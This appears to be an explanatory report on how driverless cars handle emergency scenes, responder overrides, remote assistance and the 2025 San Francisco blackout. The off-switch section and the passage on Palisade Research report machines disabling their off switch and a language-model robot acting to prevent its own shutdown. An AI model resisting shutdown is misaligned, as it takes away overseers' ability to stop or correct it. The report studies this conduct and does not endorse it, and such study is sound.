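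Suppose the robot estimates a 60 per cent chance that U is 10 and a 40 per cent chance that it is −10. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. If the robot waits, a person who knows U and chooses correctly will allow the good action and stop the bad one, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average. The robot therefore does best to leave the switch alone. If it were certain that U was 10, waiting would be worth no more than acting at once.

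The argument works because the robot treats the person's decision as information. A robot that modeled the switch as a random event, like lightning, would never do better by waiting. Ordinary Sarsa treats the stops in corridor A in much the same way, as a hazard of the route rather than a sign that someone has information the robot lacks.

The argument is weaker because people make mistakes. If the person chooses wrongly a fraction e of the time, waiting is worth 6 − 10e, which beats acting at once only when e is below 40 per cent. A robot that is 95 per cent sure its action is good will defer only if the person's error rate is below 5 per cent. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that deferring is sometimes wrong, and give the example of a car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let the toddler switch it off. But an overconfident robot could use the same reasoning to dismiss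 a competent firefighter. Making the robot less confident can also go too far, because a robot that is too unsure of what people want is of little use to them.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) argues that the original paper's assumptions about the robot's beliefs and people's errors are typically unrealistic, and works out what the robot would do under any other assumptions. *The Off-Switch Game* itself notes another limitation, which is that the robot can learn about U only from the person's decision. If it could learn U in some other way, it might do better by disabling the switch, finding out U, and then deciding for itself.

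The most important objection in an emergency is that responders and machines have different information. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that this can give a machine new reasons to disable its off switch. For example, an officer might order a car to stop without realising that it would stop on a railway crossing. As with a building's sensor readings, it seems better to send the car's warning to the officer than to let the car decide whose information is better.

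*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) states that a machine with a shutdown mechanism should shut down when someone activates the mechanism, neither block nor trigger the mechanism itself, and otherwise do its job well. The off-switch game gives a reason why a machine might meet these requirements, but it doesn't show how to build one that does.

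### How far this applies to lifts and cars

In February 2026, Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!* reported that a language model controlling a physical robot sometimes acted to prevent its own shutdown. The finding has little bearing on lifts, because the Amsterdam dispatcher has no input for the firefighters' switch and no action that could affect it. It could matter more for a car if a similar model planned the car's actions and could affect its override, but the cause of such behaviour is disputed. According to Bluedot, which runs projects on AI safety, Google DeepMind researchers attributed Palisade's earlier findings in software to ambiguous instructions rather than self-preservation.

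For cars, learned avoidance seems a more likely problem than resistance to shutdown. An override placed beneath the model ensures that the car stops when a responder orders it to, but it doesn't prevent the next version from learning to avoid streets where officers often stop cars. Engineers could check for this by training one version on records that include responders' stops and another with those stops labelled and excluded, then comparing the routes they choose.

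## Recognising emergency scenes and responders' directions

A police officer's raised hand reaches a driverless car only through its cameras and other sensors, not through a key or a wired control. The gesture is one more input to a learned controller, so the officer has to rely on the whole model working correctly. The car must detect the emergency, decide who has authority there, infer what they want and find a safe path, and it can fail at any of these steps.

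### Lights, sirens, smoke and cones

A flashing light is harder to detect than a steady one. If the light is on for half of each flash cycle, a single camera image has an even chance of showing it dark, so the software has to compare several images in a row. It also has to distinguish fire engines from other vehicles with flashing lights, such as tow trucks.

A siren can warn the car before the vehicle comes into view. Two microphones on opposite sides of the roof receive the sound at slightly different times, which gives its direction:

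sin θ = c × Δt / L

Here θ is the angle from straight ahead, c is the speed of sound (about 343 metres per second), Δt is the difference in arrival time and L is the distance between the microphones. If the microphones are 1.5 metres apart and the siren's sound reaches one 2.2 milliseconds before the other, the angle is about 30 degrees. A siren behind the car could produce the same delay, so the car needs at least one more microphone to tell front from back. Among tall buildings an echo can be louder than the direct sound, and the calculation then gives the direction of the wall that reflected it instead of the direction of the siren.

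Smoke scatters the laser pulses that many driverless cars use to measure distance, so it can look solid or hide what is behind it. Engineers can't simply make a car brake for it, because steam from a manhole can look much the same. On 20 June 2026 a car belonging to Zoox, Amazon's driverless car company, apparently drove into a fire scene obscured by smoke. Zoox then recalled all of its autonomous vehicles, according to *Zoox Recalls Autonomous Taxis After One Drives Into Active Smoke* (Barmann, 2026).

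A driverless car has to recognise that a line of cones closes a lane, which is harder than detecting individual cones. The Washington Times (2026) reports that on 18 May 2026, seven cars belonging to Waymo, the leading robotaxi operator in the United States, drove between lane-closure cones in the San Francisco Bay Area. These cones marked roadworks, but police and fire crews also use cones to close lanes.

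NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives two possible causes for Waymo's cars entering freeway construction zones. They may have failed to recognise the zone, or they may have given too much priority to avoiding other hazards. Better detection would fix only the first fault, because a car with the second could detect every cone and still enter the zone to avoid something its software ranks as worse.

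### Who is in charge, and what they want

A gesture doesn't prove who is making it, so the car has to infer the person's authority from their clothing, their position in the road and what the other traffic is doing. These clues can mislead. For example, an off-duty paramedic in a T-shirt may have a better reason to stop traffic than a car park attendant in a high-visibility vest.

It seems sensible to require different amounts of evidence for different instructions. A car could stop for almost anyone who signals it to, much as anyone may press an emergency stop. But it could require a uniform or a nearby police car before it follows a wave through a red light. However, a prankster could then hold a car in the road, possibly in front of an ambulance.

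The car must also work out which gestures are meant for it, because an officer at a junction may stop traffic on one street while waving on traffic on another. Some instructions involve no gesture. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan describes the rolling roadblock that police use on California freeways, in which a patrol car with its lights on weaves slowly across all the lanes to hold traffic back so that crews can clear debris or a crash ahead. Hogan did not know the manoeuvre when he first encountered it, but he slowed down and stayed behind the patrol car. A Waymo car tried to get past. Overtaking might have been reasonable if the vehicle ahead had been an ordinary slow, erratic driver, which is probably more common in training data.

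#### Remembering an instruction

On 8 May 2026 a Waymo car approached a junction where officers were directing traffic by hand. According to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, which summarises the company's recall filing, an officer signalled the car to stop and it did. Passing traffic then briefly hid the officer. The junction looked clear, so the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction.

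The car had detected the officer and obeyed the right instruction, but it stopped following that instruction once the officer was out of view. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles in November over this fault. Waymo had already finished updating their software on 6 November.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes Waymo cars that stopped, or were about to stop, for a school bus's flashing red lights and then drove on before the lights turned off or the stop arm folded away.

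One solution is to latch the instruction, so that the car stays stopped until somebody releases it. But an officer may walk away when the job is done without releasing the car, which would then stay in the junction indefinitely. A compromise would be to keep the car stopped while the officer is out of view, but only for perhaps 20 seconds. If the officer hasn't reappeared by then, the car would contact a remote assistant, a company employee who can send the car guidance but does not drive it. The time limit would have to be short because the stopped car may block an ambulance.

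It is too early to know whether the update for hand signals has worked. Waymo finished installing its school-bus update in November 2025. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* reports that a year later NHTSA began investigating whether that update had fixed the problem, because most of the reported incidents had happened after it. The update may still have lowered the rate of incidents, since a year of driving could account for most of them even at a lower rate, but it didn't end them.

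### Finding a way through

A driverless car may interpret a responder's direction correctly but still be unable to follow it. Suppose a fire engine blocks one lane, a hose lies across the other, and a firefighter waves the car back the way it came. A human driver might reverse, or mount the kerb to turn round. The car's software may classify these manoeuvres as unsafe or unlawful, in which case the car will probably stay where it is.

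After a mass shooting outside a bar in Austin, Texas, on 1 March 2026, one Waymo car stopped in the middle of the street and blocked an ambulance, and another stopped because of the crowd of pedestrians, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin first responders raise concerns about self-driving vehicles*. A police officer took a few minutes to drive the first car out of the way. Texas Public Radio's *Austin first responders highlight concerns with self-driving vehicles during emergencies* (2026) reports that officials thought this did not significantly hinder the response. Other responders had reached the scene within 57 seconds.

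The Police Executive Research Forum (PERF) quotes an Austin police lieutenant who has seen the same behaviour when officers close streets. He said the cars are poor at recognising new traffic patterns and freeze until they work out what is happening. Austin therefore arranged for companies to program their cars to avoid some areas, such as hospitals and fire stations. For a large emergency, the city emails the companies to ask them to keep their cars at least 1,000 feet (about 300 metres) away. These measures reduce the number of scenes a car has to recognise, but they don't help the first crew to arrive or a car already on the street.

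### Why ordinary traffic is poor preparation

Suppose a company has 3,000 driverless cars, which together encounter 300 emergencies a day. Each car then encounters one about every ten days. In between, it passes thousands of green lights, so a model trained on that driving will learn to give a green light a lot of weight. At an emergency, the model has to give more weight to an officer's raised hand.

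Engineers can correct for this by giving the rare scenes more weight in training, but a model that reacts readily to real emergencies will also react to things that resemble them, such as cones around a parked van or a tow truck's lights. If each car passes 200 of these a day, the fleet passes 600,000. A model that misclassifies only one in 1,000 of them as an emergency would raise 600 false alarms a day, twice the number of real emergencies. If every false alarm stopped a car in traffic, the cars could block more ambulances than before. Engineers therefore have good reason to make the model less sensitive, although it will then miss more real scenes.

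Staging scenes would provide more examples without the need to wait for emergencies. At a city council committee meeting in April 2026, Matt Holmes, a battalion chief in Austin's fire department, said that his department had offered to set up hose lines and junctions and give hand signals so that Waymo could practise. FOX 7 Austin reports that Waymo had not taken up the offer. The company did not attend the meeting, but said in a statement that it would keep working with the city's leaders and responders.

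Waymo trains responders in person and has launched a free online course with the Governors Highway Safety Association for police, fire and ambulance crews and tow operators, according to FireRescue1, a trade news site for the fire service. The course should help crews deal with a car that has stopped in the wrong place, but it does not improve the car's response to a raised hand, as Holmes's offer was meant to do.

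### The regulator's letter of July 2026

On 8 July 2026 Jonathan Morrison, the head of NHTSA, wrote an open letter to companies developing driverless cars. NHTSA had found "a clear pattern" of the cars interfering with police and other responders over the previous months. Some had driven into active emergency scenes. Others had blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire or traffic cones. Morrison called a car that cannot safely interact with responders "a danger to the general public".

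Morrison also rejected a likely excuse in advance by writing that emergency scenes are not "rare or extreme 'edge cases'", the engineering term for unusual situations at the limits of what a system can handle. One emergency every ten days is fairly rare for a single car, which makes training difficult, but 300 a day is routine for the company that runs the fleet, and Morrison was writing to the companies.

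The letter calls the problem a "functional insufficiency". In road-vehicle safety, this usually means that the design isn't good enough for the conditions it meets, even though nothing has broken. A company therefore can't answer this by showing that every sensor was working.

The letter is less useful as evidence. It gives no number of incidents, and CNA's *Companies must address self-driving car interference with emergency vehicles, US says* notes that NHTSA did not identify any incident or name the companies that received the letter. Local media in Texas had reported one possible example in late May, when a Waymo car partly blocked the route of fire trucks going to a burning apartment building in Dallas. Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* describes Waymo as the letter's obvious target. Waymo declined to comment to Axios, and NHTSA had not yet opened an investigation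 into the general problem.

#### What followed

Morrison promised to schedule meetings by the end of July to hear the developers' solutions. In an interview about a week after the letter, he said that crews do not bring extra people to an emergency to drive cars away (quoted in Stillman, *US aims to set guardrails for autonomous vehicle behavior*). Since then, the companies' clearest public responses have been recalls.

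News of Zoox's recall came nine days after the letter, and *Zoox issues software recall because its robotaxis may be confused by smoke* (Campbell, 2026) mentions the two together. But the car had entered the smoke in June, so Zoox might have recalled its fleet even without the letter.

Waymo's recall over hand signals is better evidence that the letter had some effect. The company began sending out the new software in mid-September, and AutoSpies reports that NHTSA and Waymo had been discussing how the cars should respond to officers directing traffic. But the crash happened two months before the letter, and Waymo may already have been working on a fix. The company told Engadget that this recall and another filed with it were "standard steps" in its approach to safety (*Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*).

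NHTSA is also developing tests of how driverless cars behave. *Trump's Transportation Department to AV Developers*, the NHTSA press release that accompanied the letter, lists these "competency standards" among work already under way. Morrison told Stillman that he wanted to finish them before the president's term ends, and that a manufacturer should be able to know "with certainty" whether its car complies. According to Sidley's *NHTSA Announces a Host of Actions on Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis, it is unclear what the standards will contain and when NHTSA will propose them.

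It will be hard to give manufacturers certainty about passing a hand-signal test. A test with one actor making one standard gesture would be objective, but a company could train its cars to pass it without making them better at following real officers, who all signal slightly differently. Varying the actors, gestures and lighting would make the test fairer, but manufacturers could be less sure of passing. Some simple cases could be tested now. For instance, an actor could signal a car to stop, and a lorry could then pass between them, which might have revealed the fault behind the crash in May.

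### How often cars fail

A fire chief would want to know what percentage of encounters go wrong, but the public evidence mostly gives the number of failures without the total number of encounters.

San Francisco has one of the longer lists of incidents. Understanding AI's *Do driverless cars have a first responder problem?* describes fire department memos that record at least 68 occasions when driverless cars interfered with responders or behaved in ways that worried them. Many of the cars belonged to Cruise, then Waymo's main rival. Without the total number of encounters, we can't calculate a failure rate, since 68 failures would be 1 per cent of 6,800 encounters but 10 per cent of 680. *Why police and firefighters in San Francisco are complaining about driverless cars* (Kerr, 2023) reports that the city's fire chief, Jeanine Nicholson, said in August 2023 that five incidents had happened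 in the past week alone. This suggests that the problem was frequent, but the total number of encounters is missing here too.

The Austin responders said that driverless cars typically obey traffic signals but had disregarded officers directing traffic in several instances. This points to a weakness in following officers' directions, though nobody counted how often the cars obeyed an officer.

Videos are even weaker evidence of how often automated cars fail to clear the way, because hardly anyone films a car that pulls over correctly. AutoSpies reports that on 14 September 2026 a hotel guest in Austin filmed an empty Waymo car in the way of a fire engine that was trying to turn into the hotel's driveway. The video is good evidence that this particular car failed to clear the way promptly.

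Waymo's safety claims mostly concern crashes. According to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, the company says that its cars have far fewer crashes causing injury than comparable human drivers. That could be true even if the cars often blocked ambulances, because crash statistics do not include delays in paramedics reaching patients.

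A survey by Linda Lim, a doctoral researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, may give a broader picture. Police1's *Survey asks police, fire and EMS* describes it as anonymous, taking five to eight minutes, and open to responders across the United States, including those who have never encountered a driverless car on a call. The survey was still recruiting in November 2026. It could show which problems are most common and whether they differ between cities. It probably won't give a reliable failure rate, because responders who have had a bad experience are more likely to take part, and few people remember cars that caused no trouble.

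Companies could calculate a rate from their cars' records, but a car that fails to recognise an emergency may record nothing unusual, so the worst failures would be missing. A better method would be to match the cars' positions against police, fire and ambulance dispatch records, which give the time and place of every call, and then review what each nearby car did. This would require companies to share data that they usually keep private. After the March shooting, Waymo gave Austin and state officials a detailed but confidential account.

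#### Three failures a day

Even without a measured rate, we can work out how good the cars would need to be. The table starts with the imaginary fleet of 3,000 cars and 300 encounters a day, then assumes the fleet grows to 20,000 cars with the same number of encounters per car.

| Correct responses | Failures with 3,000 cars | Failures with 20,000 cars |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 3 a day | 20 a day |
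| 99.9% | About 2 a week | 2 a day |
| 99.99% | About 11 a year | About 73 a year |

If the vehicles responded correctly 99 per cent of the time, which may be better than many human drivers do, the smaller fleet would still have more than 1,000 failures a year, or about three a day. Just to keep failures at three a day as the fleet grew, the company would have to raise the success rate to 99.85 per cent.

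Reaching 99 per cent overall is also harder than it looks, because the car has to detect the scene, identify who is in charge, infer the instruction and find a path. If each step succeeded 99 per cent of the time and the errors were independent, all four would succeed only about 96 per cent of the time, and the smaller fleet would have about 12 failures a day.

Many failures would delay nobody, but a few might lead to a death. Failures may also cluster, because cars that run the same software are likely to make the same mistake in the same place, as the seven Waymo cars did among the cones. An average of three failures a day could mean one stuck car on each of three streets every day, or 21 stuck cars obstructing the response to one fire each week.

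## Taking control of driverless cars

When a driverless car fails to follow an officer's directions, a responder can drive it away using its steering wheel and pedals, or the company's staff can guide or move it remotely. An official can also order the whole fleet to leave or avoid an area. These methods usually begin with a call to the company, so they can all fail when its staff are busy.

### Driving the car away

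Waymo's *Emergency Response Guide and Law Enforcement Interaction Protocol* (2025) covers the company's Jaguar cars, which have ordinary driving controls. The gear selector, parking brake and start button do not respond while automatic driving is on. To release them, a responder follows these steps:

1. Contact Waymo's staff by calling the hotline, scanning a QR code on a front side window, or pressing a button on the steering wheel.
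2. Give a name and agency. Hotline callers also have to identify the car by its licence plate or location.
3. Ask the staff to authorise manual mode and follow their instructions, which may include proving identity.
4. Try to change gear or switch the car off. If either works, automatic driving is off.

Waymo calls the controls on the steering wheel "disengage buttons", but pressing one only starts a call, and a responder can't take control until an employee answers. This makes it harder for a thief to drive off in the car, but it also means that responders need Waymo's agreement, whereas a firefighter's key in a lift works without anyone else's.

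Responders can keep a stopped car still without calling anyone. A Waymo car won't drive itself while a door is open, and responders may break a window if the doors are locked and they need to get in immediately. Opening a door therefore works much like an emergency stop, but it doesn't move a car that is blocking an ambulance.

Tesla's robotaxis also turn off automatic driving when a cabin door opens or a passenger unbuckles a seat belt. If a police car follows with its lights and siren on, the robotaxi should pull over, turn off automatic driving, lower its front windows and start a call to Tesla's staff. The officer then doesn't need to find a phone number, but this works only if the robotaxi recognises the police car.

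Tesla warns that a stationary robotaxi may still be in automatic mode. If responders can't reach the company, it advises them to surround the car with obstacles its cameras can see before they touch it. On a narrow street, this would block more of the road than the car alone.

If nobody can drive the car, responders may be able to push it. Tesla's staff can put a robotaxi in neutral or in "Tow Mode", which cancels itself and applies the parking brake if the car rolls faster than 8 km/h. Nobody can shift Waymo's Jaguar out of park unless its 12-volt supply is working. After a bad crash, a tow truck may be the only option.

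The company also manages the return of control to the car. After a traffic stop, Waymo's staff can ask the officer whether the car may drive on. This is a sensible check, since the officer knows whether the emergency is over, which the car may not be able to detect.

Each company has its own phone number and procedure, and some have more than one procedure. Waymo, for example, has separate guides for its Jaguar and Ojai models. It says it has trained more than 35,000 responders in person at more than 150 agencies, but an officer may not need that training until a year or two later, with a different company's car. A common procedure would help for the same reason that a common lift key would have helped at Grenfell Tower.

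Motional, which runs robotaxis in Nevada, keeps an employee in the robotaxi's front seat or in a car directly behind it, so responders first speak to someone in person instead of by phone (Motional, 2026). This is probably the fastest arrangement, but it needs about as many employees as a taxi company needs drivers, so a large fleet is unlikely to keep it.

### Austin and Dallas

The best-documented case of a responder taking over a driverless car happened in Austin, where a Waymo car blocked an ambulance after the shooting of 1 March 2026. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* describes a bystander's video of the scene. The car was picking up a passenger and had stopped sideways across the street while attempting a U-turn.

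A police officer arrived about 30 seconds into the video and scanned the QR code with his phone. About 30 seconds later he was able to climb into the front seat. He then took nearly a minute, while communicating with Waymo, to disengage automatic driving and move the car into a parking garage. Waymo says the whole episode lasted under three minutes.

A Waymo robotaxi blocked an ambulance responding to a mass shooting in Austin, and the ambulance driver looked for another route. The local ambulance service says the brief interference did not significantly affect patient care, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxi blocks EMS responding to Austin mass shooting*.

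The outcome depended partly on luck. Other crews were already nearby, the ambulance could take another route, and an officer who knew the procedure arrived quickly. If the same car had blocked the only ambulance on its way to someone in cardiac arrest, a three-minute delay could have mattered a great deal.

Even so, the procedure worked. The Texas Tribune's *Questions about self-driving cars amplify after one blocked an ambulance* (2026) quotes Jay Blazek Crossley, who runs a safer-transport campaign group, as saying that four years earlier police officers had no system for getting in and moving such a car.

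A similar case followed in Dallas in late May, after a natural gas explosion at an apartment building killed at least one person. *Waymo blocks Dallas road as first responders rush to explosion* (DeLatte, 2026) describes body-camera video of a county deputy constable who had to drive an empty Waymo car out of the way of emergency crews. In early March, soon after Waymo started operating in Dallas, city officials had told the Texas Tribune they were still working out how to deal with driverless cars. Crews in San Antonio, where Waymo started the same week, had already received training.

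### Cars without a steering wheel

A Zoox robotaxi has no steering wheel, so neither the officer in Austin nor the constable in Dallas could have driven one away. Under Zoox's *Law Enforcement Interaction Plan* (2025), only the company's remote staff or its support team at the scene can turn off automatic driving. A responder calls them by phone or through a speaker on the doors. Green lights on the car's ends mean that automatic driving is on.

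If the car can't move under its own power, responders need a tow truck:

1. They call Zoox to confirm that the car has stopped and automatic driving is off.
2. They chock two wheels and attach straps to the suspension at one end of the car.
3. They line up a flatbed truck and attach its winch.
4. They put skates (small wheeled platforms) under all four tyres and remove the chocks.
5. They winch the car onto the truck.

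Zoox does not say how long this takes, but it will usually take much longer than the drive to the parking garage in Austin, even if a truck with four skates is already at the scene.

The support team at the scene needs the skates because it can't release the electric parking brake. If the friction coefficient between locked tyres and a dry road is 0.7, sliding the 2,650-kilogram car takes about 0.7 × 2,650 × 9.81, or 18,200 newtons. With the wheels free to roll and a coefficient of 0.015, moving it would take about 390 newtons, which two or three people could manage.

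If nobody from Zoox is at the scene to help, responders may push the car with the reinforced bumper of their own vehicle, though this could damage the car's sensors. A police car would have difficulty moving it if the driverless car's brake were on. A 2,200-kilogram police car could push with about 15,100 newtons on the same road before its own tyres slipped. A fire engine is more than heavy enough, but its crew may have more urgent work.

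Zoox's design has one advantage in a blocked street, because the car is the same at both ends and can reverse direction without turning round. The Waymo car in Austin got stuck in the middle of a U-turn. A Zoox car could have gone back the way it came without making that turn, if its software had directed it to.

A police officer who has to move a driverless car when its software can't may need a steering wheel, even if the passengers don't. PBS's *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels* reports the view of NHTSA's Morrison that an autonomous vehicle doesn't really need one, but this view overlooks the officer. The California Assembly Committee on Transportation's *SB 1246* (2026), an analysis of a bill on driverless cars, notes that Waymo's cars already have a manual override, while Zoox's have no steering wheel to use as one.

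Instead of a steering wheel, Zoox could put a small joystick behind a locked panel, like the firefighter's panel in a lift, and limit the car to walking pace while someone uses it. The joystick would need its own connection to the steering and brakes so that it still worked if the driving software failed.

### Guiding or moving a car from a distance

A car that can't determine how to proceed may contact a remote assistant for advice. According to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), Waymo's remote assistants send back a signal about the safest action, which the car typically follows.

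The advice is therefore another input to the car's software, which still has to find a path and follow it. If the software has misinterpreted the scene, the assistant may be able to correct the error. If the software has crashed, or rejects every path out of the street, advice won't move the car, and Waymo has to send roadside staff or ask a responder to drive.

A remote driver, who steers and brakes from a distance, can sometimes move a car when a remote assistant's advice has failed to. The main difficulty is delay in the connection. During a quarter-second delay, a car moving at 8 km/h travels about 0.6 metres before the driver's command takes effect, and one moving at 40 km/h travels about 2.8 metres. Remote driving is therefore much safer for creeping round a fire engine than for joining traffic. Delay matters less when an assistant is giving advice, because the car continues to avoid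 obstacles while it waits.

Remote assistants can also be wrong. In January 2026, when a Waymo car in Austin was uncertain whether it could pass a school bus, an assistant wrongly told it that it could, and the car passed the bus illegally, according to a preliminary federal report that the Texas Tribune cites. An officer at the scene is less likely to make this kind of mistake, so a company's staff should normally defer to the officer.

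Waymo has about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for more than 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43. Half work in Arizona or Michigan and the rest in the Philippines. The most experienced belong to a US-based "Event Response Team", which deals with police, collisions and towing.

The California committee cites research by Bogg and Birrell, who found that one person can best supervise five to seven automated vehicles and can cope with nine for a short time. But they studied people who watch vehicles continuously, and Waymo's assistants respond only when a car sends a request for help. One assistant for 43 cars might be plenty on an ordinary day if each car rarely sends a request.

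Outsiders can't check this because the companies don't publish how often their cars request remote help. When US Senator Markey (2026) asked seven companies about their remote assistants, they refused to disclose how often the assistants intervene. Their standards for connection delays and staff qualifications varied widely.

### Ordering cars out of an area

A fire chief with hoses across a street would usually prefer that driverless cars stay away. An area exclusion keeps them out. In the simplest version, an official gives the company a location, its staff mark it on the fleet's map, and the cars plan their routes as if the streets there were closed. California law calls such an order an emergency geofencing message.

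Tesla asks the caller for the longitude and latitude of the closure. Coordinates avoid confusion between streets with similar names, but an officer reading them out at a noisy scene may get a digit wrong. An error of one in the second decimal place of the latitude moves the exclusion zone by 1.1 kilometres. Tesla's standard zone reaches only about 300 metres, so the scene would be outside it.

An exclusion also takes time to set up. Suppose a driverless car uses the street every four minutes, and the cars receive the order 12 minutes after the crew arrives. Three cars will have reached the scene by then, and the crew has to deal with each one individually.

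Cars already inside the area need a different instruction. After a gas leak they should leave, but if hoses are on the ground, parking may be safer. A car trying to leave may also have to pass the fire engine. The official therefore has to say what the cars inside should do, or the company's staff will have to guess.

If a car is barred from the area where its passenger lives, it has to let them out at the edge or take them somewhere else. Neither is a serious problem near a single fire, but either could be if the exclusion covers a large part of a city at night.

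### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electricity substation cut power to about 30 per cent of San Francisco. Traffic lights went dark across much of the city, where Waymo had about 1,000 cars. Waymo programs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but a car sometimes sends a request for a remote assistant to confirm that it may go.

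Waymo's cars managed well early in the outage. According to a Waymo statement quoted by Stanford CIS, the university's centre for internet law, they crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day, but a spike in their requests to assistants for confirmation created a backlog. Cars waited at junctions for an answer, and some blocked other Waymo cars. Assistants might then have to move one car before they could free another, which is hard when they deal with each car separately.

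According to the company's data, its cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more, a total of at least 53 hours. There was roughly one of these stops for every four dark signals the cars crossed, although some may have happened away from dark signals.

Some accounts report this count of stops as a count of cars. The county's transportation authority (SFCTA, 2026) writes that more than 1,500 Waymo robotaxis stalled, which is more than the company had in the city. A spokesperson told The Voice of San Francisco, a local news site, that just over 800 cars entered the affected area between noon and 11 p.m., so each made about two long stops on average. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) correctly describes the figure as a count of stoppages.

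#### What responders experienced

City dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for responders. One call lasted 53 minutes, and the dispatcher was on hold for most of it, according to a city spokesperson quoted by Futurism. Many reports describe the whole call as time on hold.

At least three Waymo cars directly hindered emergency services, according to SFCTA. They delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout. SFCTA doesn't say whether the ambulance was carrying a patient or what the delay led to.

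People had to retrieve Waymo cars by hand at least 63 times, and responders did this at least twice. But Mary Ellen Carroll, the head of the city's emergency management department, told a hearing in March 2026 that responders had moved many of the stalled cars. She said they had become "a default roadside assistance for these vehicles". Waymo agreed at the hearing that cities rely too much on responders to remove its cars.

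Sending the company's own staff would spare responders the work, but those staff have to drive through the same traffic. The California committee makes this point about roadside technicians in general, and it applies even more when the traffic lights are out.

The most effective override that evening was a phone call from Mayor Daniel Lurie to Waymo's chief executive, asking her to get the cars off the road immediately. Waymo suspended its service on Saturday evening and told its cars to pull over and park. It brought them back to their depots in groups to avoid adding to the congestion, according to Autonomous Vehicle International. Service resumed on Sunday afternoon.

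The mayor's call shows that an order to the whole fleet can work when requests about individual cars don't, but a city can't rely on its mayor having the right phone number. Waymo might also have been able to pause its service earlier. Its incident response manager told the hearing that the company had wanted passengers to finish their trips, and acknowledged that its delay in contacting the city was unacceptable.

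#### Two explanations

Soon after the blackout, experts on driverless cars suspected that the cars had lost their mobile connection to the remote assistants. The outage did affect phone networks, but Waymo blames the backlog of requests.

Waymo's explanation, a backlog, fits the evidence better than a lost connection. A lost connection could explain why a car stopped, but not why a dispatcher who had reached the hotline waited most of an hour for someone to deal with the call. Both may have contributed, so adding staff might not be enough to prevent a repeat. It would shorten a backlog but would not help a car with no signal.

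Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) attributes the gridlock mainly to the size of the outage and the number of dark traffic lights. That is probably true of the city as a whole, but it is a weaker defence for the three cars that blocked an ambulance and fire crews, since human drivers in the same gridlock could at least have tried to move aside.

These figures took months to become public. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) covers the company's silence in January. The Voice of San Francisco, citing the San Francisco Chronicle, reports that Waymo called the number of stops a trade secret and that a judge reprimanded the company for refusing to disclose it.

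### Why remote help runs out

Seventy assistants can look after 3,000 cars because the cars normally send requests for help at different times, but during a blackout many send them at once.

Suppose that N requests arrive at a steady rate over one hour, each takes an assistant m minutes, and S assistants are on duty. The work, in staff-hours, is:

W = N × m / 60

The assistants can supply only S staff-hours in one hour. If W is larger than S, a queue builds up, and the last request to arrive waits (W − S) / S hours before anyone starts on it.

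If each of the 1,593 long stops in San Francisco led to one request, and the requests all arrived over one hour and took four minutes each, they would need 106 staff-hours. In that hour, 70 assistants supply only 70. The last car would wait about 31 minutes and the average car about 15. These timings are assumed because Waymo hasn't published when the requests arrived or how long they took. The number of requests could also differ from the number of long stops, since assistants may have answered some requests within two minutes.

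The result is very sensitive to how long each request takes:

| Minutes per request | Staff-hours needed | Wait for the last car |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 53 | No queue |
| 3 | 80 | 8 minutes |
| 4 | 106 | 31 minutes |
| 6 | 159 | 77 minutes |

It is just as sensitive to timing. If the same requests, at four minutes each, had arrived evenly between noon and 11 p.m., ten assistants could have handled them. Averages over a day or a month are therefore a poor guide to whether a company has enough staff for an emergency.

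The actual waits were probably longer than those in the example, because the assistants also had to look after cars in other cities. If 20 of the 70 had been busy elsewhere, the last car in San Francisco would have waited 67 minutes. Delays also add to the assistants' work, because a stopped car can trap the one behind it, which then sends its own request for help.

#### The hotline

The hotline is supposed to be a backup for when the cars and their assistants fail. According to SFCTA, Waymo told the hearing that the surge in requests had also delayed its answers on the hotline. Busy staff slowed both the assistance and its backup, a common-cause failure like a flooded cable duct that disables two switches.

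But the hotline's failure to put responders' calls first was a bigger problem than its staffing. If 70 assistants each finish a request every four minutes, one becomes free about every three and a half seconds. Had the next free assistant always taken the next call from a responder, the dispatchers would hardly have waited. Even if only ten assistants were qualified to take those calls, one would have become free about every 24 seconds. At ten minutes each, all 31 calls would have needed only about five staff-hours.

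Responders' calls should be answered before the cars' requests, just as a firefighter's key overrides passengers' calls in a lift. A remote assistant who answers promptly may not be able to move the car, but can at least give a responder control of it. The takeover in Austin took under three minutes when help was easy to find, but in San Francisco the same steps would have begun with a long wait.

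### What Waymo has changed

Within days of the blackout, Waymo announced an update to its whole fleet that gives the cars information about power cuts, so that they can cross dark junctions "more decisively", according to Smart Cities Dive (2025). The company also promised to improve its emergency procedures and training for responders. By the March hearing, it had given its hotline staff more training and created a system for dealing with the most urgent problems first.

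The software update probably matters most. In the example with four-minute requests, halving the number of requests would eliminate the queue. To get the same result by hiring, Waymo would need 107 assistants on duty instead of 70, and most of the extra staff would have nothing to do on an ordinary day. But the update also means that cars now cross some junctions without a check that was once considered worthwhile. Waymo's record of more than 7,000 crossings suggests that the risk is small, but it includes crossings that an assistant had confirmed were safe.

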